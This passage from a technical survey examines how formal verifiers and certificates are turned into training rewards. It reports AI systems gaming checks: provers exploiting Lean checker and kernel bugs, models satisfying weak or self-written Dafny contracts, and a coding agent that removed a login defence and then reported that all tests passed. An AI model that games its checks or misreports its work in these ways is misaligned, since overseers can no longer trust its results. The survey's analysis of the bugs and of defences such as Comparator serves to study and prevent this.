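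This scorer had a large exploitable bias, which defenders of certificates say a sound checker does not have. However, only one of the three provers exploited it. The audit removed nothing from the other two, or from any prover on the three other benchmarks.

Vamshi and Yang attribute the false proofs to the bug from 2025, but the two cases don't match exactly. In 2025 the theorem never entered the environment, whereas here it must have, because Lean could list its axioms. They also used a version of Lean that did warn about the placeholder in a similar false proof, according to a test reported in Zhu's discussion. The server may instead have missed a warning that Lean gave.

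### Breaking the checker without anyone knowing

After the DeepSeek case, GasStationManager (2025) warned more generally, in *A more robust RL pipeline?*, that training pipelines "incentivize the models to break the proof checker". Provers get their reward directly from the checker, so if the checker has a flaw, enough exploration will find it, and training will then reinforce whatever exploits it. Developers would see only a rising success rate and "would not be notified" that the checker had been broken.

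One remedy would be to plant false theorems in the training set, since an accepted proof of any of them reveals a flaw. GasStationManager warned that if developers discard every model caught this way, they may end up with models that have learned to avoid such traps. In the same discussion, Jason Rute added that a language model may not try to prove an obviously false statement.

GasStationManager also asked two language models, o3 and Claude Opus 4, to read one of DeepSeek's false proofs without access to Lean. Both objected to the faulty line, but they also rejected a valid proof whose tactics they couldn't follow. Newer models would probably do better, but they would still be learned judges, so their objections are more useful as warnings than as a reward.

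Lean's design makes the worry more serious, because a Lean file can redefine Lean's syntax and run arbitrary code while Lean processes it. Mathematicians value this because it lets them create their own notation and tactics. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?*, by two specialists in formal methods, points out that Lean was not originally designed as a barrier against malicious agents. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, now classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as "malicious" submissions.

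### False proofs that the kernel accepted

An axiom audit is reliable only if the kernel is correct. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1. Lean's kernel accepted the disproof, and so did nanoda, an independent kernel written in another programming language. Lean reported that the proof used no axioms (Openwall, 2026), so the audit that Vamshi and Yang used would have passed it.

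The disproof was false. Lean's kernel had skipped a check on an unusual kind of data type. Nanoda did make that check but had an unrelated bug, and the disproof exploited both flaws. Lean's developers, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, say they pushed a fix one hour after receiving the report, and that nanoda's developers had fixed their bug a week earlier. Kumar was making a point, not training a prover. His company uses a formally verified checker, and anyone who read the disproof could tell that it was a cheat.

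The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) credits Patrick Hulin, who used GPT-5.6 Sol, with finding another kernel bug, which was fixed six days before the Collatz one. In September, the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) announced fixes for three more, all reported by an OpenAI researcher who used internal models. The checker nanoda also accepted one of the resulting false proofs. Another false proof relied on a 32-bit counter that overflowed and wrapped around, much like the number that rolled over to zero in the carrier-landing simulator.

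That makes five routes to a false proof in under eight weeks. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* points out that other proof assistants have had such bugs too. These bugs are more dangerous to a training run than a faulty server message, because a contradiction implies every statement, so a policy that can prove one contradiction can earn the full reward on every theorem.

### Exact arithmetic and fast arithmetic

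Many mathematical claims depend on a calculation, and a checker can get the calculation wrong. Standard floating-point arithmetic gives 0.1 + 0.2 as 0.30000000000000004. A checker that uses it would therefore accept the false claim that 0.1 + 0.2 is greater than 0.3, while a checker that uses exact fractions would reject it.

Such small errors matter when a system is trying to set records. Suppose an AI system has to fit 50 points into the smallest possible square, with every two points at least 1 unit apart, and the checker allows errors of up to a millionth. The system can shrink the best known arrangement by one part in a million and claim a new record without any new idea. A checker that uses exact fractions and allows no error would reject the shrunken arrangement.

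Lean offers a similar choice between exactness and speed. The kernel can carry out a calculation step by step from the rules of the logic, which is slow. With native evaluation, Lean compiles the calculation and runs it as an ordinary program, and the kernel accepts the answer without checking it. The manual warns that this can produce invalid proofs if the compiled program and the kernel would give different answers.

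Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a very short false proof that Lean marked as checked. The fault was outside the kernel, in a function that cuts up strings of text. The notes for Lean 4.34.0 describe a mismatch between that function's mathematical definition and its compiled code.

Lean lists native evaluation as an extra axiom, so a scorer can refuse every proof that uses it. This would also reject some honest proofs. GasStationManager found native evaluation in 11 miniF2F solutions by another prover, Kimina. The one that o3 helped to examine used it only to count a small set.

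### How far patching and rechecking go

Jason Rute replied to GasStationManager that developers can shrink the part of the system worth attacking to a small amount of heavily inspected code. Lean's developers have since built a tool for this, *Comparator*, which takes the theorem statement from a file that the user controls. It compiles the submission in a sandbox and exports the proof as inert data. Then it confirms that the submission proves the same statement, compares the axioms with a permitted list, and checks the proof with the kernel, and also with nanoda if the user asks. It does not check that the statement means what its author intended. The three failures in training and search would all have earned no reward under this procedure.

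Rechecking also takes little compute. *Lean4Lean* describes a kernel written in Lean that runs 20% to 50% slower than the official one and can check Lean's whole mathematical library. A scorer needs to run a second kernel only on proofs that the first one accepts, and there are few of those on hard problems. Rute suggested running a fast check inside the training loop and a stricter one at intervals.

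Repairs to the checker also last, because Lean's developers keep known false proofs, such as *Test "nat-rec-rules"*, as tests that every kernel must reject. After each fix, a lab can recheck every proof it has rewarded and count how many were false.

Separate kernels are less independent than they look. Nanoda shared one of the September bugs with the official kernel, and the kernel in *Lean4Lean* had the Collatz bug because its code for those data types is a port of the official code. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) recommends nanoda only if users have the latest version. Running two kernels reduces the risk, but by less than it would if their bugs were independent.

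Fixing the checker also doesn't change a policy that has already been trained. In August 2026, more than a year after Lean users had explained the bug, the small DeepSeek model was still writing proofs that depended on the placeholder. Developers who find such a flaw late may have to retrain the model.

Nobody knows how many faults remain. In *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?*, two specialists bet $256 on whether, within a year, a flawed AI-generated proof will pass Comparator and then survive 48 hours of expert scrutiny. Both expect more bugs. The one betting against it, who writes extensions for Lean, argues that exploits break easily and that experts have many ways to probe a suspicious proof. For example, Lean immediately rejects the malformed data type from the Collatz disproof when someone writes it as ordinary source code. This is a good argument for famous theorems,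 which experts will examine closely, but a training run may reward thousands of proofs that no expert ever reads.

For training, a better defence is to limit what the policy may submit. The Collatz bug and the three September faults all require specially constructed input that ordinary source code does not produce. A scorer that accepts only ordinary proof steps, exports the result and checks its axioms therefore blocks the known kernel exploits as well as the failures outside the kernel. In December 2025 Rute wrote that AI systems had rarely exploited Lean's quirks. The models that found the kernel faults came later, and *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?* raises the possibility that some of OpenAI's finds were reward hacks during training, but Lean's release notes attribute the finds to deliberate adversarial testing.

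## Does the specification say what was meant?

Even a checker with no bugs will reward a program that meets a bad specification. Tan's MIT thesis from May 2026 documents this happening during a training run.

### A reward of 0.58

Tan trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight language model, on programming problems translated into Dafny. Each task gave the model a description in English, a contract, and an empty program body to fill in. Tan used 618 tasks for training and held back another 265 for testing. A program earned 0 if it changed the contract or used a command that switches verification off. Otherwise, it earned 1 if Dafny verified it, 0.1 if it compiled but didn't verify, and 0 if it didn't compile.

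In this run, the average reward on the held-out tasks rose from 0.022 to 0.581 over 430 training steps. The reward includes some credit for compiling, so 0.581 isn't quite the share of programs that verified. That share would be about 53% if every failed program had compiled. A model whose programs had almost never verified now appeared to solve more than half the tasks.

Tan then looked at the model's programs for five held-out tasks, the only tasks logged at each checkpoint. The programs had become short, and they barely changed from one checkpoint to the next. One task was a packing problem whose contract required only that the result be at least 0. The model's program returned 0, and Dafny correctly accepted it.

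Another task asked for the remaining area of a farm with sides a and b. The contract required the result to equal RemainingFarmArea(a, b), a helper function that the task defined as ab − a − b + 1. The model's program just called the helper.

Tan counts both as specification hacking, but they do different kinds of harm. The packing program gives wrong answers. The farm program correctly returns 12 for a farm of 5 by 4, and it is a hack only because Tan wanted the model to learn to write algorithms and it copied one from the question. Either flaw ruins a task as an exercise, but a weak postcondition also lets incorrect programs pass.

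Tan defines a "hack rate" as the share of verified programs that altered the contract or used a forbidden command. These two programs did neither, so they don't count as hacks. Five tasks out of 265 are too few to estimate how much of the 0.581 came from programs like these.

### What the repair cost

To repair the data, Tan started again from a larger collection of 2,334 Dafny tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 rated each one from 0 to 3 on its difficulty, on how faithfully the contract matched the English description, and on how much of the solution the contract gave away. Tan kept 1,149 tasks. Only 196 of the 677 tasks from the first run's source survived, compared with 294 of 443 from DafnyBench, a collection of programs that people wrote in Dafny. (Some of the rejected tasks may have been too easy and not badly specified.)

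Training on the filtered tasks went much worse. The held-out reward rose from 0.003 to 0.247 after 120 steps and then fell to 0.097. The reward on the training tasks fell too, so the model wasn't simply memorising them. The final reward of 0.097 doesn't show that any of the model's programs verified, because it would earn the same if 97% of them compiled and none verified.

Part of the difficulty is that this training method compares several attempts at the same task and learns only from differences in their scores. Suppose each of eight attempts has a 2% chance of verifying. All eight then fail 85% of the time, and the verifier's verdict gives the model nothing to learn from. At a 50% chance, all eight get the same verdict less than 1% of the time. The weak contracts had supplied plenty of tasks that the model could solve on some attempts, so filtering them out made the reward more reliable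 but left the model with less to learn from.

For a third run, Tan switched to a model with 30 billion parameters and let it revise each program up to three times using Dafny's error messages. The share of held-out tasks for which it produced a verified program within four attempts rose from 5.4% to 32.5%, then ended at 31.1%. The thesis's abstract gives the improvement as 9.7% to 31.1%, but 9.7% is the final reward of the previous run, which used a smaller model and allowed one attempt per task.

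The revisions contributed little, since 87 of the 90 successes among the logged held-out attempts came on the first try. Tan also deliberately kept tasks whose contracts revealed a little of the solution, so the 31.1% may still include some hacks.

### Specifications that hold for the wrong reason

Researchers who never train on a verifier can inherit the same problem from their data. *EXVERUS* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents software that repairs proofs for Verus, a verifier for Rust programs. One of its test sets came from Dafny programs that others had translated into Verus. Many of the contracts were tautologies, which made the programs trivial to verify. Yang and colleagues asked a language model five times, in slightly different wording, whether each task was trivial, and dropped the task if most of the answers were yes. This left 67 tasks. Building a dataset by keeping whatever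 verifies favours weak contracts, just as training does.

Some tautologies are harmless. The introductory example in *EXVERUS* has the precondition n ≥ 0 for a variable that can't be negative anyway. That clause excludes no inputs, so the program still has to work on all of them. But a postcondition that is always true makes the specification useless, because every program meets it. A precondition that is always false does the same, because it excludes every input and the program doesn't have to work on any of them. This has been a problem in formal methods for decades.

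In logic, "if P then Q" is true whenever P is false. A contract has this form, with the precondition as P and the postcondition as Q, so if no input satisfies the precondition, the program may return anything.

The same thing happens in temporal logic, where engineers call it vacuous satisfaction. Take the requirement "always, if a request arrives, someone eventually answers it". A help desk satisfies this formula if it answers every request, but also if it has taken down its request form so that no requests arrive. Engineers can detect this by replacing "someone eventually answers it" with something impossible and checking again. If the system satisfies the new formula too, no request ever arrived, and the original result is no evidence of how the system handles requests.

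When engineers verify a finished design, vacuity usually points to a mistake, such as a model in which requests can't occur. A system in training can cause vacuity through its own actions. If an agent runs the help desk and is rewarded for every day without an unanswered request, it can earn the full reward with almost no work by taking down the request form. The designers could also require at least one request a day, but an agent that can file requests could then file one and answer it itself. The requests therefore have to come from a source the agent doesn't control.

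A related failure occurs in reactive synthesis, where software computes a controller directly from a temporal-logic specification, without training. No controller can work in every environment, so engineers typically write the specification as "if these assumptions about the environment hold, then the controller provides these guarantees". For example, a delivery robot that has to pass through a corridor might be required to guarantee that every parcel arrives, on the assumption that the corridor will be free of people again and again. The assumption is reasonable, since no robot can deliver through a corridor that stays crowded forever.

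But the robot could also park across the exit while people are inside. They can't leave, so the corridor is never free again. This makes the assumption false and the whole specification true, although the robot delivers nothing. The synthesis software could return either a controller that delivers parcels or one that blocks the exit, because both satisfy the formula.

The safest remedy is to assume only what the controller can't influence. For example, the shield for the hot-water tank relied on limits to the flow through an open valve, and the learner couldn't change those limits. Where the controller can influence whether an assumption holds, engineers can require it to always leave the environment some way to meet that assumption. The robot would then have to keep the exit clear.

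Unlike the robot, an ordinary program can't make its own precondition false, because its caller chooses the input. That protection disappears if the model also writes the precondition.

### Who writes the contract

For the famous theorems, experts wrote or vetted the statement before any prover started work. In Tan's runs, the contracts came from a dataset and the model was not allowed to change them, so it could exploit existing gaps in them but not add new ones.

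This arrangement has to be enforced, so Ma and colleagues recover the contract from every submitted program and compare it with the original. A complete proof of an altered contract scores below a genuine partial proof of the original, so the model never gains by altering the contract.

Rewards are easiest to hack when a model earns them for meeting a contract that it writes itself. Researchers have reason to try this because writing contracts by hand is slow. *Re:Form* reports that two computer scientists needed about 220 hours to write contracts for 50 beginner-level programs. At that rate, the 2,334 tasks that Tan started with would take more than 10,000 hours. But the model can create a loophole in any task, since an empty contract is the easiest to prove.

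This is how the model in *Re:Form* came to write trivial contracts for existing programs. While its reward depended only on the code compiling and verifying, Dafny accepted more and more of its contracts, but their quality kept falling, because the model was leaving out the clauses that it couldn't prove. The researchers then added a reward for contracts at least as strong as a reference contract for the same program. Dafny can check this by proving two statements:

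- Every input that the reference contract allows, the new contract allows too.
- On those inputs, the new postcondition implies the reference postcondition.

The extra reward stopped the decline, though it slightly lowered the acceptance rate. But another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had written the reference contracts, and a reward of this kind can't require more than its reference does.

### Rewarding a contract for what it rules out

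In *SpecRL*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced the reference with tests. They ran each program on several inputs, recorded the outputs, and had a language model propose plausible wrong outputs for the same inputs. Because the programs are deterministic, they could not produce those wrong outputs. A good contract should therefore reject all of them, and a contract's score is the share it rejects.

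Their main example is a program that returns the largest number in a list, or −1 if the list is empty. One contract applies only to non-empty lists and requires the result to be at least as large as every element. A better one applies to all lists and also requires the result to be an element of the list if the list isn't empty. Dafny can verify the program against either contract.

| Input | Wrong output | First contract | Better contract |
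|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 | 14 | Accepts | Rejects |
| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 | 100 | Accepts | Rejects |
| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 | 3 | Rejects | Rejects |
| Empty list | 99 | Accepts | Accepts |

The first contract scores 0.25 and the better one 0.75. The last row is a case of vacuous truth. Any number is at least as large as every element of an empty list, so the better contract still needs a clause for that case.

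A graded score keeps rewarding improvements to a contract after a comparison with a reference has stopped doing so. Huang and colleagues give the example of a program that reports whether a list contains an item with a given name. The reference contract required a matching item to exist if the program reported finding one, but it didn't restrict when the program could report finding none. A program that always answered "not found" would satisfy it. The reference rejected two of eight wrong results. A model trained to match or beat the reference added a clause about the first item in the list, and the resulting contract rejected five. That contract was provably stronger than the reference, so it received full reward, and improving it could not raise the reward further. The model trained on wrong outputs found a contract that rejected all eight.

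The tests alone don't remove the incentive to write empty contracts. In this scheme, a submission earns 0.05 for containing readable code, 0.15 for compiling, 0.30 for verifying, and up to 0.50 for the wrong outputs that its contract rejects. An empty contract that verified would earn 0.50 without rejecting any wrong outputs, while a detailed contract that Dafny couldn't prove would earn 0.20. To prevent this, Huang and colleagues give zero to trivial contracts, such as those with the postcondition "true" or the precondition "false". They also give zero to submissions that contain assumptions or change the program.

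They didn't test what the zero-reward rule contributes. Their ablations, in which they removed one part of the reward and retrained a model with 1.5 billion parameters, covered the other two safeguards. With the full reward, the model's contracts rejected 22.2% of the wrong outputs on a set of difficult programs. Without the reward for rejecting wrong outputs, they rejected 19.1%. Without the reward for verifying, they rejected 29.4%, but the share of programs that verified fell below the 1.7% measured before reinforcement learning, because the model had learned to write strict contracts that it couldn't prove. The requirement to verify and the tests therefore each block the easiest way of satisfying the other.

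With a 7-billion-parameter model, the share of wrong outputs rejected rose only from 18.2% to 24.3%, so about three-quarters still got through. The tests also check whether a contract matches the program, not whether it matches what the program was meant to do. If a program meant to return the largest number had a bug and returned the smallest, the best-scoring contract would say that it returns the smallest.

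### Looking for a conflict before training

The same idea can test a contract that comes from a dataset, as long as someone knows a few correct answers. The contract for Tan's packing task would do very badly, because it accepts every wrong answer that isn't negative. Designers could also use the verifier to check whether a program that always returns 0, or an empty list, meets each contract in the dataset. This check would have exposed the packing task before training began, but not the farm task, where the contract fixes the correct answer.

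In *SpecGuard*, Biyani and Dvijotham (2026) look for a different fault, a contradiction between the task description and its tests. In one example, the task required keeping a defence against hijacked login sessions, but someone had corrupted a test so that it passed only without the defence. A coding agent removed the defence and reported that all the tests passed.

Biyani and Dvijotham's software uses a language model to translate the task description into a Lean specification without seeing the tests, then translates the tests separately. If the two conflict, Lean can prove that no program satisfies both. They tried this on software tasks whose tests they had altered to contradict the description. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the system proved a conflict in 51.1% of these tasks and wrongly reported no conflict in 8.1%. When the same model simply judged the tasks, it wrongly reported no conflict in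 39.8%. However, the system reached no conclusion in 34.9% of its runs, and it raised false alarms on 6.0% of the unaltered tasks, compared with 2.3% when the model judged them directly.

A conflict check can't find a contract that is too weak. For example, "The result is at least 0" is compatible with almost any test of the packing program. The proof also applies only to the translations, which a language model wrote. When Biyani and Dvijotham had 60 of the proofs audited by hand, 52 rested on faithful translations, and the other eight were valid but proved something other than the original task.

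### Are specifications easier to audit than behaviour?

Defenders of certificates reply that people can at least read a contract before training starts. If the contract is correct, it covers every program the model writes, whereas people who inspect behaviour see only a sample.

Tan's packing contract seems to support them, because anyone who reads "the result is at least 0" can see that it doesn't describe a packing problem. But nobody had read through hundreds of contracts before training, and Tan found the problem afterwards by reading the model's outputs. Running the packing program on a single example would also have exposed the hack, without any knowledge of Dafny. The farm task's program, by contrast, always gives the right answer, so testing it wouldn't reveal anything odd, and only someone who read the contract would notice that it contained the solution.

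Readers also have to notice what is missing from a specification, which is harder than spotting a mistake. The reference contract for the item search looks sensible and is true of the program, but it has no clause for the "not found" case. Wrong outputs helped here because they gave readers a concrete result that the contract should have rejected.

The audit of the 60 translations is more encouraging for the defenders, because people could identify the unfaithful ones by comparing them with the task. But the sample was small and the comparison was manual. A practical compromise would be to use the model's behaviour to decide which contracts to read, starting with those it satisfies with suspiciously short programs.

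For larger software, reading the contract isn't enough, because it may apply to a different program from the one people use. In one of Ma and colleagues' experiments, an agent had to fix a bug in a real Python project and write a separate, simplified program that modelled the correct behaviour. The verifier checked only the simplified program, while the project's own tests checked the fix. Before training, the agent produced a verified program in 76.1% of its attempts, but its fix passed the tests in only 59.6%. So in at least 16.5% of attempts, the agent produced a verified program but its fix failed the tests. Training raised the two success rates to 88.1% and 72.5% at their best, but the gap between them barely narrowed.

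## Does the guarantee survive translation into a number?

A checker's verdict on a finished product becomes a reward without losing information. If the reward is 1 when Lean accepts a proof and 0 otherwise, a policy's expected reward equals its probability of producing an accepted proof. The policy with the highest expected reward is therefore the one most likely to satisfy the specification.

But an untrained system rarely earns such a reward, and a robot that runs all day has no finished product to check. In both cases designers turn the certificate into a reward for each step. This conversion can go wrong even if the specification, the certificate and the checker are all correct.

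### Paying for the margin

A barrier condition is an inequality, so an action either meets it or doesn't. For continuous motion, the condition can be written ḣ + γh ≥ 0, where ḣ is the rate at which h changes and γ is the coefficient called α in the robot-and-wall example. Engineers have trained simulated walkers and a four-legged robot by adding ḣ + γh to the task reward at every step. They reasoned that a policy that maximises this quantity would also keep it above zero.

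A policy can raise this reward by satisfying the condition by a wider margin than the certificate requires. Over a whole run, the ḣ term adds up to the final value of h minus its starting value, whatever happens in between. The γh term adds reward at every step, and it adds the most deep inside the safe set.

Suppose a robot arm has a joint whose angle s must stay between −1 and 1, so h = 1 − s², and let γ = 1. The arm earns 0.5 per step for holding down a lever, which it can do only at s = 0.9. While the joint is still, ḣ is zero and the barrier term equals h. Holding the lever therefore earns 0.5 + 0.19 = 0.69 per step, while idling at s = 0 earns 1.00, all from the barrier term. Moving from 0 to 0.9 also subtracts a one-time 0.81 through the ḣ term. The best policy is therefore to leave the lever alone, even though both positions are safe and meet the barrier condition, and nothing in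 the certificate favors idling.

The preference comes from the size of h, which has no meaning in the certificate. If the engineers multiply h by 0.1, it still certifies the same set under the same condition, but idling earns 0.10 per step and holding the lever earns about 0.52. The shape of h matters too. The function 1 − e^(20(s−1)) − e^(−20(s+1)) is nearly flat inside the safe set and drops steeply at its edges. It certifies almost the same angles as 1 − s², but holding the lever earns about 1.36 per step while idling still earns 1.00. Engineers who choose between these functions are weighting a hand-written reward, and the safety proof doesn't help them choose.

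The coefficient γ has opposite effects in the two uses. A larger γ in a safety filter lets the machine approach the boundary faster, but in the reward it adds more for staying far from the boundary, which makes the policy more cautious.

This reward causes no trouble when the task's goal is also the deepest point of the safe set. A pole balanced on a cart should be upright, which is also the angle farthest from falling over. But many tasks take a machine near its limits, such as cornering fast in a car or reaching for a high shelf with a robot arm.

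### Paying only for violations

The obvious fix is to penalise only violations, as Yang and colleagues did with their humanoid. This removes the incentive to idle, but a large enough task reward can still outweigh the penalty. For example, the arm might earn 1.5 per step by forcing the joint to 1.1, where h is −0.21.

| Where the joint stays | Task reward per step | With ḣ + γh added | With the penalty only |
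|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0 (safe) | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| s = 0.9 (safe) | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| s = 1.1 (unsafe) | 1.5 | 1.29 | 1.29 |

Under both rewards, the best policy now violates the specification. A penalty five times as large would prevent this, but as with the delivery robot's collisions, the engineers can't determine from the barrier function how large the penalty must be.

### Extra rewards that cancel out

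Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that one kind of extra reward never changes which policies are best. Designers choose a potential Φ, which assigns a number to each state, and add

β · Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

to the reward at every step. Here β is the discount factor, the number below 1 that multiplies a reward for each step of delay. Writing Φ₀, Φ₁, Φ₂ for the potentials of the states that a run passes through, the extra rewards add up to

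(βΦ₁ − Φ₀) + β(βΦ₂ − Φ₁) + β²(βΦ₃ − Φ₂) + …

The βΦ₁ in the first bracket cancels the −βΦ₁ in the second term, β²Φ₂ cancels in the same way, and so on. After T steps, only −Φ₀ and βᵀΦ_T remain. If the potential is bounded, βᵀΦ_T shrinks to zero as T grows, so every run from the same start receives the same extra total, −Φ₀, under any policy.

The factor β is easy to forget. Suppose two neighbouring positions have potentials 0 and 3, and β = 0.9. Moving forward gives a reward of 2.7. Moving back gives −3, which is discounted to −2.7 because it comes a step later, so the round trip adds up to zero. Without β in the formula, moving forward would give 3 and moving back would still give −2.7 after discounting. The agent would then gain 0.3 from each round trip, which is the kind of error that made the bicycle go in circles.

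Episodes that end need another condition. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) gives the standard rule that the potential must be zero in every final state. In theorem proving, this means that a prover that stops halfway must lose all its credit for partial progress. Letting it keep any of that credit changes the objective. For example, suppose a half-finished proof earns 0.6, a complete proof earns 1, and a failed attempt earns 0. A prover whose attempts at a complete proof fail half the time would average 0.5, so it would do better by always submitting the half-finished proof.

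The potential may also change during training, for example if engineers keep retraining a neural network that serves as the certificate. Bahrpeyma explains that the sum still cancels as long as the value subtracted when the system leaves a state equals the value added when it arrived. If the state's potential was 3 on arrival and retraining has since raised it to 5, the value subtracted must still be 3.

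### Harmless or useful, but not both

Using h as the potential solves the problem of the idle arm, because the barrier now contributes the same total to every policy and holding the lever earns more than idling. But the unsafe position still earns 1.5 per step and is still the best. Müller and Kudenko (2025) note that this kind of shaping preserves the ranking of all policies by return, not only which ones are optimal. The shaped reward is therefore equivalent to the original in Skalse and colleagues' terms, and it favours a hack whenever the original does.

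Designers who want the certificate to remove a hack must therefore add a term that does not have the potential form. *Robusta* (2021) restates the second half of the 1999 theorem, which says that for any such term, there is some environment and some original reward for which every policy that is optimal under the new reward is suboptimal under the original one. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a soccer player that earns extra reward for touching the ball and may learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win.

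A potential-based term can't remove a hack from the original reward, and any other term can add one. The theorem doesn't imply that other terms do harm in every environment. If the original reward favours crashing, for example, a collision penalty has to change the best policy to fix that. But designers can't rely on the theorem for a term that can change the best policy, so they need a separate argument that the change is the one they wanted.

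A potential-based term can still make learning faster. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that it has the same effect on a learner as changing its initial estimates of how much reward each action leads to. The certificate then serves as a first guess, which experience gradually overrides. Klassen points out that the ideal potential is the best total reward obtainable from each state. With that potential, the best obtainable shaped reward is zero from every state, which makes learning easy. A bad certificate used this way can slow learning. But no certificate used this way changes the optimal policy, so even a good one can't make that policy safer.

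Kim and Yun consider such a potential for Lean proofs. It would track the expected success of the proof so far, growing with each error-free step and collapsing at the first error. Nobody can compute that expected success exactly. Kim and Yun present the potential as a model of what a good step-by-step reward should look like, and they don't claim the theorem's guarantee for their own method.

### Lyapunov shaping

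A Lyapunov function certifies that a system settles at a target. It is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and it falls at every step. When a controller chooses the actions, engineers look for a function W that some available action can always reduce. Any policy that reduces W at every step then brings the system to the target.

Westenbroek, Castañeda and colleagues (2022), in *Lyapunov Design for Robust and Efficient Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, add W(next) − W(now) to a cost that the robot minimises. This looks like potential-based shaping, but β is missing, and here the omission is deliberate. The added term equals

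[β · W(next) − W(now)] + (1 − β) · W(next).

The part in square brackets cancels over a run. The rest is a penalty for every step the robot spends away from its target. This penalty is zero when β = 1 and grows as β falls and the robot gives less weight to future rewards.

A small example shows what the Lyapunov term does. A cart at position x should end up at 0. At each step it can shift by any amount u, with a penalty of x² + u². If β = 0, only the current penalty counts. The shift can't change x², so the penalty is lowest at u = 0 and the cart never moves. Adding the Lyapunov term with W = x² changes the penalty to (x + u)² + u², which is lowest at u = −x/2, so the cart halves its distance to the target at every step. If all future penalties count equally (β = 1), the cart covers about 62% of the remaining distance at each step, with or without the Lyapunov term.

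Westenbroek and colleagues want shorter horizons because they allow learning from much less data. They trained a four-legged robot to follow commands precisely with five minutes of data from the real machine, using a W they designed by hand from a very crude model. For a cart that swings up a pole, they took W from a value function learned in simulation, and fine-tuning needed a single ten-second run on the hardware. They also prove that with a good enough W, even policies far from optimal stabilise the system.

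The charge is much less likely than the barrier reward to make a robot neglect its task, because W is lowest at the target. A barrier function is highest far from the boundaries, which may not be where the target is. But a mistake in W does more damage the more W influences the policy. If the engineers wrongly centre W on position 1, the cart with β = 0 goes to 1 and stays there, while the cart with β = 1 still goes to 0. Westenbroek and colleagues therefore recommend a small β only when W is close to a true Lyapunov function for the real system.

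*Lyapunov Robust Constrained-MDPs* (2021) gives three reasons for adding a Lyapunov term to the reward: to learn faster, to guide the system towards robust behaviour when it has no good estimate of future reward, and to guarantee stability during learning. A potential-based term can speed up learning, but it can't make a stable policy optimal if the original reward favours an unstable one.

### Rewards read off an automaton

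Temporal logic has a different translation problem. A formula such as "always avoid the stairs, and visit the charger again and again" describes behaviour that never ends. Software translates the formula into an automaton that reads events as they happen. A Rabin automaton pairs each list of accepting transitions with a list of rejecting ones. A run satisfies the formula if, for at least one pair, accepting transitions keep occurring for ever and rejecting ones eventually stop.

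In 2014 Sadigh and colleagues proposed a natural reward, which is positive for each accepting transition of a chosen pair and negative for each rejecting one. They claimed that if some policy satisfies the formula with certainty, then for a suitable pair and a large enough penalty, the policy with the highest reward also satisfies it with certainty. Hahn, Perez and colleagues showed in *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2018) that this claim is false.

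Part of the problem is that a formula only requires accepting transitions to keep occurring, whereas a reward depends on how often they occur. Suppose one policy is certain to make an accepting transition every ten steps, while another has a 0.5 probability of entering a loop where every step is accepting and otherwise never makes an accepting transition. The first policy is certain to satisfy the formula and earns an average of 0.1 per step. The second satisfies it only half the time but earns an average of 0.5. Increasing the penalty for rejecting transitions doesn't help if the second policy makes none. The patrol robot that risked destruction on the dangling wire also accepted a lower chance of satisfying its formula in exchange for more frequent accepting transitions.

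Another counterexample does not depend on frequency. A robot starts in one room of a two-by-two grid. Rooms A and B are next to the starting room, and the room diagonally opposite is forbidden. At each step the robot can rest or go. If it goes, a fair coin flip determines which of the two adjacent rooms it enters. The formula requires the robot to settle permanently in either A or B and never to enter the forbidden room.

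The right policy is easy to find. The robot goes once, which takes it to A or B, and then rests forever. This satisfies the formula with certainty.

The automaton has one pair for settling in A and another for settling in B, and the designers must choose one before training. Suppose they choose the pair for A. Half the time the robot lands in A and rests. Otherwise it lands in B, where resting would satisfy the formula but earns a charge at every step. To have any chance of reaching A, the robot must go again. The coin then takes it back to the start or into the forbidden room, with equal probability. If V is its overall chance of reaching A,

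V = ½ + ½ · ½ · V,

so V = 2/3. The policy with the highest reward enters the forbidden room a third of the time, although a policy that never does so was available. Choosing the pair for B gives the same result. The specification, the automaton and the detection of events are all correct, and the whole fault lies in the reward.

### A reward that pays once

Hahn and colleagues repair both faults. They replace the Rabin automaton with a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton, which has a single list of accepting transitions instead of pairs. At one point the automaton's next state depends on a guess about how the run will continue, and the agent makes that guess as an extra action. In the four rooms, the robot can commit to B after landing there, so nobody has to choose a room in advance.

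They also stop rewarding every accepting transition. Instead, each one ends the run with a small probability 1 − ζ, and the agent then receives a single reward of 1. If accepting transitions continue forever, the agent is certain to receive this reward, however rare those transitions are. The expected reward is now 1 for the reliable policy and 0.5 for the gambling policy, which are exactly their chances of satisfying the formula.

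This works only if ζ is close enough to 1. A policy might make 20 accepting transitions on its way to a dead end that violates the formula. With ζ = 0.9, it would still collect the reward 88% of the time, and would beat the best possible policy if that one satisfied the formula, say, 50% of the time. With ζ = 0.99, the violating policy would collect the reward only 18% of the time. Hahn and colleagues prove that some threshold for ζ always exists, but it depends on details of the environment that the designers usually don't know. If some policy can satisfy the formula with certainty, however, any ζ works in theory.

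In practice, the result depends on the value of ζ. In one test, an agent chose between a path with many accepting transitions that failed to satisfy the formula and a path that satisfied it but had no accepting transitions until the end. At low values of ζ, the learning algorithm did not distinguish between the paths and chose each equally often, so it satisfied the formula half the time. Above a certain value, it switched abruptly to the good path. But a very high ζ makes rewards rare. At 0.9999, an agent has to make 10,000 accepting transitions on average before it receives one. The method found the best achievable probability of satisfying the formula in all 21 test problems that Hahn and colleagues list, but the largest had only 122 states.

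### What no plain reward can express

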